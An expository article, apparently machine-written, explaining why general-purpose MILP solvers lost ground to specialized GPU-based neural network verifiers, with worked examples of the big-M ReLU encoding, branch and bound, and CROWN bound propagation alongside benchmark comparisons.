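# Why general-purpose MILP solvers lost ground to specialized neural network verifiers

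## The verification problem and how a general-purpose solver attacks it

Neural network verification is the task of proving mathematically that a trained network behaves in a stated way on every input in a given set. The usual test case is an image classifier, which can change its label for a picture after an alteration that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Attack programs search for adversarial examples, but a failed search does not prove that none exist. A verifier has to produce either that proof or a counterexample.

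Most of the work deals with networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so verifying it can be written as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP, or MIP for short), an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be integers. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi, CPLEX, SCIP and Cbc accept any MILP. Specialized verifiers accept only neural network properties and run their own search, and from about 2020 they overtook the general-purpose solvers on most image-classification benchmarks. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that they are two to three orders of magnitude faster, especially on large networks. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) had already asked how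 much a bespoke solver could gain over a generic one, in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. Researchers still disagree about where the gain comes from.

### From a property to a mixed-integer program

The task is to prove that f(x) > 0 for every input x in a box, where each coordinate has a lower and an upper limit. For robustness, the box holds all images whose pixels differ by at most ε from a given image, and f is the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. As Bunel and colleagues point out, a linear property of the outputs can be encoded in one extra layer at the end of the network, which then outputs a single number. If the minimum of f over the box is positive, the property holds; otherwise, the minimizing input is a counterexample. Finding the minimum would be an easy linear program without ReLUs, but they make the problem NP-hard,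 so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance.

The integers come in one ReLU at a time. Write v for the value that enters a ReLU and y = max(v, 0) for the value that leaves it, and suppose that proven pre-activation bounds l ≤ v ≤ u are at hand. If l ≥ 0, then y = v throughout the box. If u ≤ 0, then y = 0 throughout. Either way the ReLU is stable and needs no integer variable. An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u, and for it the standard description, the big-M encoding, adds one binary variable z and four inequalities:

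- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ v
- y ≤ u·z
- y ≤ v − l·(1 − z), with z equal to 0 or 1

Setting z = 0 turns the third inequality into y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and, by the second, v ≤ 0. Setting z = 1 turns the fourth into y ≤ v, so y = v and v ≥ 0. The binary variable z therefore selects between the two states of the ReLU. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) present this encoding with a proof in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* and build their verifier on it.

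Solvers cannot work with the switch directly, so they relax it and let z take any value from 0 to 1. What remains for v and y follows from a little algebra. The third inequality says z ≥ y/u. The fourth, divided by the negative number l, says z ≤ 1 + (y − v)/l. A suitable z exists exactly when the lower limit does not exceed the upper one, and clearing the fractions gives

y ≤ u·(v − l)/(u − l).

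This line, together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v, encloses a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which gives the triangle relaxation its name. It is also called the Planet relaxation, after a verifier by Rüdiger Ehlers. For a ReLU considered alone, no convex relaxation can be smaller. Tjeng and colleagues add that a smaller one is possible if we use the fact that v is a weighted sum of earlier, bounded variables.

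The triangle's height and width depend on l and u, so the quality of the whole program depends on these bounds, which must be computed first. Interval arithmetic pushes the input limits through the network layer by layer and takes very little computation. Solving two linear programs per neuron gives tighter bounds but takes much more computation. Bound propagation, which passes linear inequalities backwards through the layers, lies between the two. Tjeng and colleagues start with intervals and call the linear-programming solver only for neurons whose sign the intervals do not determine.

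Their experiments show how much unstable neurons affect verification time. Two networks that classify handwritten digits each have 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently. In one, an average of 121 ReLUs were unstable per image, and verification took 3.5 seconds. In the other, the average was 546, and verification took 136 seconds.

### A network with two neurons

A very small network shows the whole procedure. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs, which receive a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2. The output is

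f = 2.5 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b).

The claim to prove, f > 0, is true. When a and b are both positive, the two ReLUs add up to a + b = 2·x1, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, the sum equals that one, which is also at most 2. So the minimum of f is 0.5.

Both a and b range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable, and the upper edge of each triangle is y ≤ v/2 + 1. Adding the two edges gives (a + b)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2, which can reach 3. The relaxed linear program therefore returns a minimum of 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. This is better than the −1.5 from interval arithmetic, but the sign is still wrong, so the relaxation proves nothing. One optimal point is (1, 0), where a = b = 1, each relaxed ReLU outputs 1.5 instead of the true 1, and both binaries equal 0.75. Every other input with x1 = 1 also gives −0.5. At the corner (1, 1), for example, the binaries are 1 for a and 0.5 for b.

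Branch and bound fixes the failure by splitting the problem into cases. It keeps a list of open cases, or nodes, takes one from the list, splits it in two, computes a lower bound on f for each half, and discards any half whose bound is positive. The natural way to split on a ReLU is by its state, which gives the case a ≤ 0, where ReLU(a) = 0, and the case a ≥ 0, where ReLU(a) = a.

| Node | Lower bound on f | What follows |
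|---|---|---|
| root, no split | −0.5 | split on a |
| a ≤ 0 | 0.5 | proved |
| a ≥ 0 | −0.5 | split on b |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | 0.5 | proved |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | 0.5 | proved |

The case a ≥ 0 does not improve the bound because the optimal corner at the root, (1, 1), already satisfies a ≥ 0. Only the split on b removes the remaining slack in the second triangle. The finished tree has three leaves, and the solver solved five linear programs to build it.

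In the MILP, splitting on a fixes its binary variable z to 0 or 1. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) shows that this is the same as changing a bound in the triangle, where z = 0 sets u to 0 and z = 1 raises l to 0. A verifier can therefore branch on ReLUs without integer variables, which is one reason it can work without a general-purpose solver.

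In the worst case, each unstable neuron doubles the size of the tree. The procedure is still complete, because each leaf is an exact linear program once every ReLU has a fixed state. A verifier that stops at the root is incomplete and would have to return "unknown" on this network.

### What the solver does between input and answer

Modern solvers add many other techniques to this loop. In the lecture *Branching*, Berthold (2024), a developer of the commercial solver Xpress, quotes a pioneer of the field as calling MIP solvers "a bag of tricks".

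The solver first runs presolve, which rewrites the problem before any search begins. Gurobi's *Advanced Algorithms* (2022) lists presolve's purposes as shrinking the model, making the linear algebra better behaved, tightening the formulation and finding sub-structure. For example, in Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming*, the constraint 2·x1 + 2·x2 ≤ 1 on two non-negative integers forces both to zero, so presolve can remove them. For a ReLU network, the valuable part of presolve is tightening l and u. The most prominent technique for this looks at one linear constraint at a time, according to *Constraint Integer Programming*, Achterberg's dissertation on the solver SCIP. Applied to the weighted sum that feeds a neuron, this technique is again interval arithmetic, so a user who supplies better bounds gives the solver information the technique would not have found. In the two-neuron network,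 the bounds −2 and 2 are already exact, so presolve cannot tighten them.

Next the solver relaxes all the binaries and solves the root linear program. If the result is fractional, it can look for cuts, which are added linear inequalities that exclude the fractional point without losing any integer solution. Gurobi's primer gives an example with five binary variables and the constraint 6·x1 + 5·x2 + 7·x3 + 4·x4 + 5·x5 ≤ 15. Suppose the relaxed solution sets x3, x4 and x5 to 3/4 each. Their coefficients add up to 16, so the three cannot all be 1, and x3 + x4 + x5 ≤ 2 is a valid cut that the fractional point violates. According to Gurobi, cuts are generally thought to have contributed more than anything else to progress in integer programming. But each cut makes the linear programs harder to solve, and Achterberg warns that too many damage numerical stability. Some solvers therefore add cuts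 only at the root, while others also add them deeper in the tree. Suitable cuts would settle the two-neuron example at the root.

If cuts do not solve the problem, the solver begins a tree search, which requires solving a long series of linear programs, usually with the simplex method. The feasible region of a linear program is a polyhedron, and if the program has an optimum, one of the corners attains it. The simplex method keeps track of one corner at a time, described by the constraints that are tight there. A pivot exchanges one of these constraints for another, which moves the method to a neighbouring corner. Each pivot requires solving linear systems with a matrix that the solver keeps in factorized form. The dual simplex method starts from an intersection of constraints that lies outside the feasible region and has an objective value no higher than the optimum. The objective value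 never falls as the method moves towards feasibility, so every intermediate value is a valid lower bound. This suits branching because a child node differs from its parent in a single bound, so the dual method can start from the parent's optimum. When the solver moves directly from parent to child, it can also reuse the old factorization. The main alternative, the barrier method, moves through the interior of the polyhedron. In timings from Gurobi's *Die Algorithmen* (2016), it took about half as long as dual simplex when starting from scratch, though it used four processor cores and dual simplex used one. But nobody had found a good way to restart it from a nearby solution, which is needed for a tree of thousands of similar programs.

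The solver must also choose which fractional binary to split on. The textbook rule picks the most fractional one, meaning the one closest to 0.5. In Achterberg's tests on ten sets of general MILPs, this rule needed 219 percent more time than SCIP's default rule, and choosing at random needed 226 percent more. Berthold attributes this poor performance partly to linear programs with many equally good solutions. The two-neuron network is a small example. At (1, 0) the binaries tie at 0.75, at (1, 1) only b is fractional, and at (1, −1) only a is. The rule's choice depends on which of these points the simplex method returns.

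Pseudo-costs measure how much branching on each variable has raised the lower bound so far in the search. Each time the solver branches on a variable, it divides the rise in the bound by the change in the variable, and it averages these gains separately for the downward and upward branches. In the example, starting from (1, 0), forcing the binary of a from 0.75 down to 0 raises the bound by 1, a gain of 4/3 per unit, while forcing it up to 1 gains nothing. The averages take almost no computation to maintain, but they are not yet available at the top of the tree, where the choices matter most. Berthold also notes that they are all zero when a problem has no objective. This matters for verification because one can pose the problem either as minimizing f or as a search for any input with f ≤ 0, and only the minimization produces gains to record.

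Strong branching tests candidate variables before choosing one. For each fractional variable, the solver temporarily imposes both branches and either solves the two linear programs or, as *Information based branching* describes, runs a limited number of dual simplex pivots to get a lower bound on the change in the objective. In Achterberg's tests, full strong branching used 75 percent fewer nodes than the default but took 95 percent longer. *Branching rules revisited*, by Achterberg, Koch and Martin, proposed a compromise called reliability branching, which uses strong branching on a variable until its pseudo-costs rest on enough observations (eight, in SCIP's usual setting) and then uses the pseudo-costs instead. *Branch Ranking for Efficient Mixed-Integer Programming via Offline Ranking-based Policy Learning* (2022) describes it as the default in many solvers, including CPLEX and SCIP.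 These rules evaluate a binary variable by its effect on linear programs, without considering where its neuron is in the network.

The solver also runs heuristics that look for good feasible solutions, because in ordinary optimization a good solution lets it discard every node that cannot beat it. In verification, feasible solutions are easy to find, since running any input through the network yields one, and a verifier can discard a node as soon as its bound is above zero. So when the property is true, finding better solutions does not let the solver discard more nodes, and the order in which it visits nodes does not affect the size of the tree for a given branching rule. When the property is false, the solver can stop as soon as it finds an input that violates the property.

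### Nodes and time per node

The running time of any such search obeys a simple identity:

total time = number of nodes × time per node.

A solver's running time is the number of nodes it explores multiplied by the average time per node, and an experiment by Tjeng and colleagues shows that these two factors can change by very different amounts. They took one digit classifier, removed one optimization from their verifier at a time, and recorded the nodes explored and the time spent on the main MILP. With every optimization on, the mean was 1.9 nodes and 0.08 seconds, and the median image needed no nodes at all. When they computed the bounds over the whole space of images instead of the small box around each image, the mean rose to 650 nodes and 56 seconds. When they replaced the bounds l and u in the encoding with a single symmetric constant, it rose to 1,279 nodes and 133 seconds, and the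 verifier ran out of time on 3 percent of the images. Dividing the means gives roughly 0.04, 0.09 and 0.10 seconds per node. Between the first case and the last, the node count grew almost 700-fold and the time per node about 2.5-fold, so nearly all of the slowdown came from exploring more nodes.

The identity leaves out the time spent before the search tree exists. In the same figures, the full version spent 3.44 of its 3.52 seconds per image computing bounds at that stage. This time can be counted as part of a very slow root node, but a verifier that computes bounds faster also saves time here, even on problems that need no branching.

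Each of the usual explanations for the decline of the general solver is a claim about one of the two factors:

- Slow linear programs concern the time per node. Bunel and colleagues call them a bottleneck that can grow significantly with the size of the network, and the move to graphics processors is aimed at the same factor.
- Generic branching concerns the number of nodes. A rule that picks the wrong ReLU near the root may pay for it in every subtree below.
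- Weak relaxations also concern the number of nodes, because a bound that stays negative forces another split, as it did in the case a ≥ 0.

The time a solver spends on each node affects how many nodes it needs. After a split, it can recompute the bounds of all the other neurons, which shrinks their triangle relaxations and reduces the number of nodes, but Bunel and colleagues found that this does not always save enough time to make up for solving the extra linear programs. Cuts and strong branching also add work at each node to reduce the number of nodes. A verifier that processes each node very quickly can be faster overall, even with a looser bound and a much larger tree.

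## The case for general-purpose solvers

The argument for general-purpose solvers is that, without writing a search algorithm, users get a complete procedure, decades of work on presolve, cuts and heuristics, and the freedom to add any linear constraint. Supporters can make this argument while accepting that specialized verifiers process each node faster. Experiments also provide some support, mainly on small networks and when another program supplies the solver with tight pre-activation bounds.

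### What comes with the solver

Branch and bound makes the solver complete without extra work by the user. Even a complete verifier leaves some questions open under a time limit, but Tjeng and colleagues point out that the user can settle more of them by raising the limit. A longer limit doesn't help an incomplete verifier that has returned "unknown".

The encoding covers most of the layers found in image classifiers. The shortcut connections of residual networks, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it back in, are linear. Batch normalization and dropout are linear too once training is over. Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, y = max(x1, …, xm), needs one binary variable a_i for each input x_i. Write l_i for the lower bound of x_i, and U_i for the largest upper bound among the other inputs. The constraints are

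- a_1 + … + a_m = 1
- y ≥ x_i for every i
- y ≤ x_i + (1 − a_i)·(U_i − l_i) for every i

Exactly one binary equals 1, and for that input the last inequality becomes y ≤ x_i, so y equals x_i. For every other input the right-hand side is at least U_i, which y cannot exceed anyway. An input whose upper bound lies below another input's lower bound can never be the largest, so MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, drops it before writing the program. It likewise ignores output labels that cannot have the highest score anywhere in the box.

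The property can also combine linear conditions with "and" and "or", and the input set can be a union of polyhedra. The user can have the solver minimize the distance to the nearest adversarial example instead of checking whether one exists within a distance ε. Tjeng and colleagues do this for three common measures of distance without adding any integer variables.

A MILP can also express sparse attacks, in which the attacker may change only a few pixels but may change them by any amount. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, but a MILP can state the restriction with one binary variable per pixel, which allows that pixel to change only if the variable equals 1, and one inequality that limits the sum of these variables. In *FocusBranch*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) gave Gurobi a MILP of this kind for budgets of three to six pixels. Gurobi verified 1,245 of the 1,817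 candidate cases on fully connected networks, but none on the larger convolutional networks. The paper's specialized verifier, also called FocusBranch, verified 1,599 cases on the fully connected networks and 1,200 on the convolutional ones. The general-purpose solver could therefore be applied to a new kind of problem with little programming, but it was effective only on the smaller networks.

Specialized verifiers had less of this freedom. According to Zhang and colleagues, bound-propagation methods such as β-CROWN could not use constraints that link neurons in different layers, a limit their own method removes. In a MILP, such a constraint is one more row. However, someone still has to write the program that translates a network into a MILP. Older versions of Venus2, a verifier built on Gurobi, could not run convolutional networks, and Zhang and colleagues report no result for Venus2 on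 the residual networks in their tests.

### MIPVerify in 2017

The early complete verifiers used either MILP solvers or solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logical search with reasoning about linear arithmetic. The best-known SMT-based verifier, Reluplex, was designed for ReLUs. MIPVerify, which used a general-purpose MILP solver, was still two to three orders of magnitude faster at finding the nearest adversarial example.

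Most of MIPVerify's advantage over a plain MILP came from work done before the search. It first bounds each neuron with interval arithmetic, then uses linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. Within each stage, it skips the lower bound if the upper bound shows that the neuron is always off. The first layer never needs linear programs, because the pixels vary independently and interval arithmetic is therefore exact. When Tjeng and colleagues skipped the interval stage, the mean time for computing bounds more than doubled, to 7.66 seconds per image. The number of search nodes did not change, so the staging saves time without weakening the MILP.

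With these measures, MIPVerify handled convolutional and residual networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, using eight processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Tjeng and colleagues reported that this was several orders of magnitude more than any complete verifier had handled before. The problems were easier than that number suggests, because most of those ReLUs were stable within the small box around an image and needed no binary variable.

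The result that drew the most attention was an exact adversarial error rate for a whole test set. For one classifier of MNIST handwritten digits, with each pixel free to change by up to 0.1, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 4.38 percent of the images and proved the classifier robust on the rest. Tjeng and colleagues describe this as the first exact measurement of its kind. Earlier work could only bound the true rate, with a lower bound from the failures an attack had found and an upper bound from the images an incomplete verifier could not prove robust.

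Tjeng and colleagues also suggested that adding a middle stage between interval arithmetic and linear programming might bring further gains. The later experiments that favoured the general solver used a similar approach.

### The same solver with better bounds

When Zhang and colleagues tested their verifier in 2022, they built a new baseline, α-CROWN+MIP. It computes the pre-activation bounds with α-CROWN, a bound-propagation method that optimizes its ReLU slopes, and passes the big-M encoding with these bounds to Gurobi, a general-purpose solver that does the entire search.

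One of their test sets was oval21, a benchmark of 30 robustness properties from the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Attacks had found counterexamples for three of the properties, so at most 27 were provable. The three best entrants of 2021, including the overall winner α,β-CROWN, each proved 11. α-CROWN+MIP proved 15, and Venus2, which also gives Gurobi cuts derived from dependencies between neurons, proved 17. α-CROWN+MIP was also faster than α,β-CROWN, averaging 301 seconds per property against 395. On the older oval20 benchmark, it also left few properties unsolved but was slow.

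Zhang and colleagues found that the solver did so well because it explored far fewer branches than the specialized verifiers. The cuts it added before branching were often strong enough to settle a property with little further search. They also report hard instances on which specialized verifiers time out while a MILP solver finishes fairly quickly, sometimes without branching at all, so the "bag of tricks" is worth its computing time there.

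The lead on oval21 is small, and the comparison is uneven because the 2021 entrants' scores come from the competition's published data, whereas the Venus2 code dates from July 2022. The success of α-CROWN+MIP is also only partly due to the solver, since its bounds come from the same family of methods that its rivals use.

The order was reversed on cifar10-resnet, a second benchmark from the same competition, which consists of 72 properties of residual networks that classify small colour photographs. α-CROWN+MIP proved 46 of them, VeriNet proved 48, and α,β-CROWN proved 58. Two other entrants proved fewer than α-CROWN+MIP.

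A third comparison tests 200 images on each of the seven SDP-FO networks, which come from earlier work on semidefinite relaxations. Most of these networks were trained on adversarial examples, which makes them hard to verify. The table gives the share of images that each method proved robust and its average time per image. The last column is an upper limit on that share, because no verifier can prove an image robust when an attack succeeds on it.

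| Network | α-CROWN+MIP | β-CROWN | Limit set by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 56.5% (224 s) | 70.5% (21 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 27.0% (361 s) | 46.5% (32 s) | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 52.5% (130 s) | 54.0% (12 s) | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 46.0% (63 s) | 44.0% (6 s) | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 48.5% (16 s) | 46.0% (6 s) | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 32.5% (231 s) | 41.5% (50 s) | 53.0% |
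| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix-4 | 52.5% (78 s) | 50.5% (6 s) | 57.5% |

The general solver verified more images than β-CROWN on three networks and fewer on four, and was slower on all seven. Zhang and colleagues gave the solver 600 seconds per image and took the β-CROWN figures from an earlier paper, so the time limits were not matched. The solver fell furthest behind on CNN-B-Adv, where it verified 27 percent of the images and β-CROWN verified 46.5 percent in about a tenth of the time.

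The solver averages between 16 and 78 seconds per image on the three networks where it leads, and between 130 and 361 seconds on the other four. A plausible explanation is that it does well when bounds and cuts leave a small tree, and falls far behind when the tree is large because each node takes so much computation. Zhang and colleagues did not report the node counts that would confirm this for these networks.

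### Small networks and small subproblems

Comparisons like these also leave out some of the problems on which a general solver does best. Of the eight scored benchmarks in the 2021 competition, Zhang and colleagues used only two. They excluded three others because these consisted of small fully connected networks that a MILP solver can handle directly. That was sensible for testing a new method, but a reader who sees only the two benchmarks they used will underestimate the general solver.

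In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) ran several complete verifiers on six fully connected digit classifiers with 5 to 10 layers of 50 to 200 neurons, using 100 images per network and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. MIPVerify decided more cases than β-CROWN on five of the six networks. On the smallest, it decided 80 and β-CROWN 47. The exception was the largest network, with nine layers of 200 neurons, where β-CROWN decided 59 and MIPVerify 53.

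The margin probably overstates MIPVerify's advantage. Xu and colleagues ran β-CROWN with its default settings, and it found no counterexamples on any of the six networks, whereas MIPVerify found 11 on the smallest alone. Running β-CROWN on a GPU instead of a CPU changed its total by at most one image per network, which suggests that something other than arithmetic speed limited it. MIPVerify still leads on the same five networks if we count only proofs of robustness.

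Small problems also arise inside larger ones. FocusBranch, the verifier for sparse attacks, searches over sets of pixels and uses bound propagation to discard whole groups of sets at once. When it has narrowed a case down to one set and the bound still fails, it cannot split further, so it passes the remaining problem to Gurobi. Only the few pixels in that set can change in this problem.

Deng and colleagues tried using a complete specialized verifier for this last step. They replaced Gurobi with α,β-CROWN on their smallest network, which has 384 neurons, with three free pixels per subproblem and all other settings unchanged. The α,β-CROWN version was on average 10 times slower.

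Deng and colleagues do not explain the slowdown. One possible reason, inferred from the size of the problem, is that nearly all ReLUs are stable when only three inputs are free. The MILP would then have few binary variables, and presolve or the first linear program might solve it. A verifier built to process thousands of subproblems in parallel would have nothing to parallelize but would still need to set up for every call. Verification with Gurobi took less than a tenth of a second per image on average on this network, which fits this explanation because even a short setup time would add substantially to the total.

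The test also covers only one network and one pixel budget. Across all 13 networks and all budgets, FocusBranch used a MILP at any point in only 7.4 percent of the verified cases. The test result supports keeping a general solver for very small leftover problems, but it provides no evidence about networks with thousands of unstable neurons.

### Fewer binary variables

A better formulation of the problem can also help general solvers, with no change to the solver. Xu and colleagues show that some binary variables in the big-M encoding are unnecessary.

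The method starts from the identity ReLU(v) = (v + |v|)/2. Suppose the solver minimizes a sum that includes |v|. If |v| has a positive coefficient, the minimization pushes the term that stands for |v| down to its true value, so the program needs no binary variable for it. If the coefficient is negative, the minimization pushes the term up, and only a binary variable can stop it at the true value. In the triangle relaxation, a positive coefficient pushes y down onto the two lower edges, where y equals the true ReLU output, while a negative one pushes it up to the slanted edge.

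In the two-neuron network f = 2.5 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), minimizing f still requires both binaries because both coefficients are negative, while maximizing f requires neither. When we compute both a lower and an upper bound for any neuron, each unstable ReLU in the previous layer needs its binary in exactly one of the two programs, so together the programs use half as many binaries as the standard encoding.

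The trick works only for the last layer of ReLUs. In earlier layers the absolute values appear in the constraints rather than in the objective, so minimizing the objective does not force them to the right value. Xu and colleagues argue that the binary variables in those layers cannot be removed unless P = NP. Their verifier, LayerABS, avoids this restriction by computing bounds one layer at a time, treating each layer in turn as the last. The tighter bounds then make more neurons stable in later layers.

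Xu and colleagues compared the new encoding with the standard one on ten small fully connected networks. Excluding runs that timed out, the new encoding took 10.0 to 34.4 percent less time. Including them, it took 1.8 to 23.5 percent less, and the solver decided one to six more images per hundred within the time limit. On seven hard cases with a limit of 20,000 seconds, the new encoding was always faster, in one case taking 5,865 seconds where the standard encoding took 15,168.

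The baseline in this test may be too weak. Xu and colleagues write the standard encoding with the same constant M = max(|l|, |u|) on both sides of zero instead of the separate bounds l and u. Tjeng and colleagues had found that using a single constant can multiply the number of nodes several hundredfold. The new encoding uses the same constant for its remaining binaries, so the comparison is fair, but it does not measure how much the trick would save on top of the better encoding from 2017. In any case, savings of this size would not close a gap of two or three orders of magnitude on large networks.

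### Whether different verifiers solve different instances

A verifier that solves fewer problems overall can still be worth running if it solves some that the top-ranked verifier cannot. Competition rankings don't show this, because they add up scores without comparing which instances each verifier solved.

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared eight complete verifiers, five of which run on CPUs and three on GPUs. Testing them on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images each, took roughly 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. König counted the instances each verifier solved and also computed its marginal contribution, the number of instances the group as a whole could not solve without it. König concluded that the top verifiers "strongly complement rather than consistently dominate each other".

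In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both had competitive scores on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other missed, which suggests that the verifiers complement each other. Results on 2,500 properties of MNIST networks with ReLUs are less clear evidence. At least one of the three GPU-based verifiers solved 2,308 of the properties, but all three solved only 948, and one weak verifier would be enough to lower the second number.

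None of this evidence measures a general-purpose solver directly. König considered MIPVerify but left it out because the framework used to run the older verifiers did not support it for robustness properties. The most similar verifier in the study is MN-BaB, which includes a full MILP encoding as one of its modes. The case for running a MILP solver alongside a specialized verifier therefore rests on the hard instances that Zhang and colleagues describe and on the general finding that different search methods fail on different instances.

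König ran every verifier with its default settings, as a newcomer would, whereas competition entrants tune theirs to benchmarks they have seen in advance. Tuning could remove some of the difference between verifiers.

### Whether the solver's answer is a proof

A complete MILP verifier returns a proof only if its solver calculates correctly, an assumption that Deng and colleagues state explicitly in their soundness theorem. Commercial solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. They also accept solutions that violate a constraint, or miss an integer value, by less than a small tolerance.

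The big-M encoding can magnify such an error. Suppose the solver accepts z = 0.00001 as equal to 0. The constraint y ≤ u·z should force the neuron's output y to 0, but it allows an output of 0.01 when u = 1,000, compared with 0.00002 for a tighter bound of u = 2. Tight pre-activation bounds therefore improve reliability as well as speed, and Tjeng and colleagues credit their formulation and presolve with much better numerical behaviour.

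Such an error is fairly harmless in verification. A tolerance enlarges the set of points the solver accepts, so the minimum it finds can only be too low. At worst, the solver reports a violation that does not exist, and anyone can check for this by running the reported counterexample through the network, as Deng and colleagues do with theirs.

Rounding is more dangerous when it makes a bound too tight than when it makes it too loose. If the computed upper bound of a neuron is just below zero but the true one is just above, the encoding fixes the neuron at zero and excludes real inputs. A cut with badly rounded coefficients can exclude a real solution, and a linear program solver can return an optimum slightly above the true one. When the margin is thin, any of these errors can cause a false property to be reported as verified.

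Much of this also applies to specialized verifiers. They too compute pre-activation bounds in floating point, often at lower precision on graphics processors, and α-CROWN+MIP takes its bounds from such a computation. But specialized verifiers avoid two of the solver's weak points. When they split on a neuron, they fix its sign directly, so they need no integer tolerance. As Zhang and colleagues show, their lower bound is also valid for any permitted setting of its adjustable parameters. If the optimizer stops early, the bound is looser but still correct, apart from rounding in the final evaluation.

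The experiments above do not measure how often rounding leads to a wrong proof in either family, but they did reveal wrong proofs caused by a coding error. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for bound propagation, reported "verified" for some sparse attacks although adversarial examples were known. The method was sound, but the code treated every input as lying between 0 and 1, and the networks in question used a different scale. Several independent programs, including the plain MILP, found these adversarial examples.

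## The case for cheap bounds computed on a GPU

Solving a linear program at every node is practical when the network is small or the tree has few nodes. On larger networks each program has thousands of variables, and the solver works through the programs one at a time. Researchers who build specialized verifiers regard this as the main bottleneck. They replace the exact optimum at each node with a bound that may be slightly looser but needs far less computation, and they use the saved time to process more nodes. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) likewise reports that MILP encodings do not scale to large networks, while the leading verifiers combine branch and bound with bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs).

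A verifier can use looser bounds if it computes them fast enough to make up for the extra branching. Each extra level of splitting at most doubles the tree, so a verifier that processes each node in a thousandth of the time can add roughly ten levels below every leaf (2^10 = 1,024) without taking longer overall. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested a verifier of this kind on 100 properties of Base, a small classifier of colour photographs. It explored about 510,000 branches per property, compared with about 1,000 for a verifier based on linear programs with similar branching rules, and finished in a tenth of the time, though on different hardware.

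### Why simplex runs badly on a GPU

A GPU applies the same operation to thousands of numbers at once. It is fast when the numbers sit in regular blocks and no result has to wait for another. Little of the work in the simplex method fits this pattern. Each pivot starts from the corner that the previous one reached, so the pivots must run in order however many processors are free. Within a pivot, the solver works with a factorized matrix that is mostly zeros. Skipping the zeros saves a lot of arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but the remaining numbers are scattered, and many of the calculations on them depend on one another's results.

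Running many linear programs side by side does not solve the problem, because each has its own factorization and needs a different number of pivots. Some other methods for linear programs rely on matrix products and do suit a GPU, but the tree search in a MILP solver usually depends on simplex.

General solvers also lose the structure of convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at every position in an image. The first layer of Base has 384 weights, which deep-learning software applies directly. Written as rows of a linear program, the layer has up to 98,304 non-zero coefficients, because each weight appears at 256 positions.

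A verifier can still save time by stopping dual simplex early, since the bound is valid after every pivot. Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* on a network that classifies colour photographs. They stopped Gurobi's dual simplex at the first pivot after it had run for as long as 400 iterations of their GPU method. The bounds were much worse than the optimum, and the running time did not fall by a comparable amount, which they attribute to slow simplex iterations.

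That test put simplex at a disadvantage in one respect. It bounded the network's outputs for whole images without a search tree, so the solver could not start from a parent node's optimal solution.

### One backward pass

CROWN, a bound-propagation method published in 2018, computes a lower bound on f without any solver. It starts from the output, written as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs, and replaces each ReLU with a straight line that cannot make the sum too high. The choice of line depends on the neuron and on the weight c in front of its output y:

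- For a stable neuron the line is exact, either y = v or y = 0.
- For an unstable neuron with negative c, a larger y lowers the sum, so CROWN uses the upper edge of the triangle, u·(v − l)/(u − l).
- For an unstable neuron with positive c, a smaller y lowers the sum, so CROWN uses a line below the ReLU, α·v, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

This leaves a weighted sum of the values v that enter the ReLUs. Each v is itself a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN replaces each v with that sum and repeats the procedure until only the network's inputs remain.

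In the two-neuron network, f = 2.5 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b), with a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2. Both weights are −1 and both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper edge is v/2 + 1 for each. Substituting it gives

f ≥ 2.5 − (a/2 + 1) − (b/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (a + b)/2 = 0.5 − x1.

A linear function on a box is easy to minimize by setting each input to whichever limit lowers the sum. With inputs between −1 and 1, the minimum of c1·x1 + c2·x2 + d is d − |c1| − |c2|. Here that is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which equals the linear program's value. Interval arithmetic gave −1.5 because it allowed both ReLUs to reach 2 at the same time. The backward pass keeps both neurons as functions of x1 and x2, so x2 cancels out.

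The same calculation works at every node of the search tree. The split a ≤ 0 replaces the line for that neuron with y = 0, and a ≥ 0 replaces it with y = v.

| Node | Weights on a and b | Constant | Weights on x1 and x2 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| root | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | −1, 0 | −0.5 |
| a ≤ 0 | 0, −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a ≥ 0 | −1, −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5, −0.5 | −0.5 |
| a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 0 | −1, 0 | 2.5 | −1, −1 | 0.5 |
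| a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 | −1, −1 | 2.5 | −2, 0 | 0.5 |

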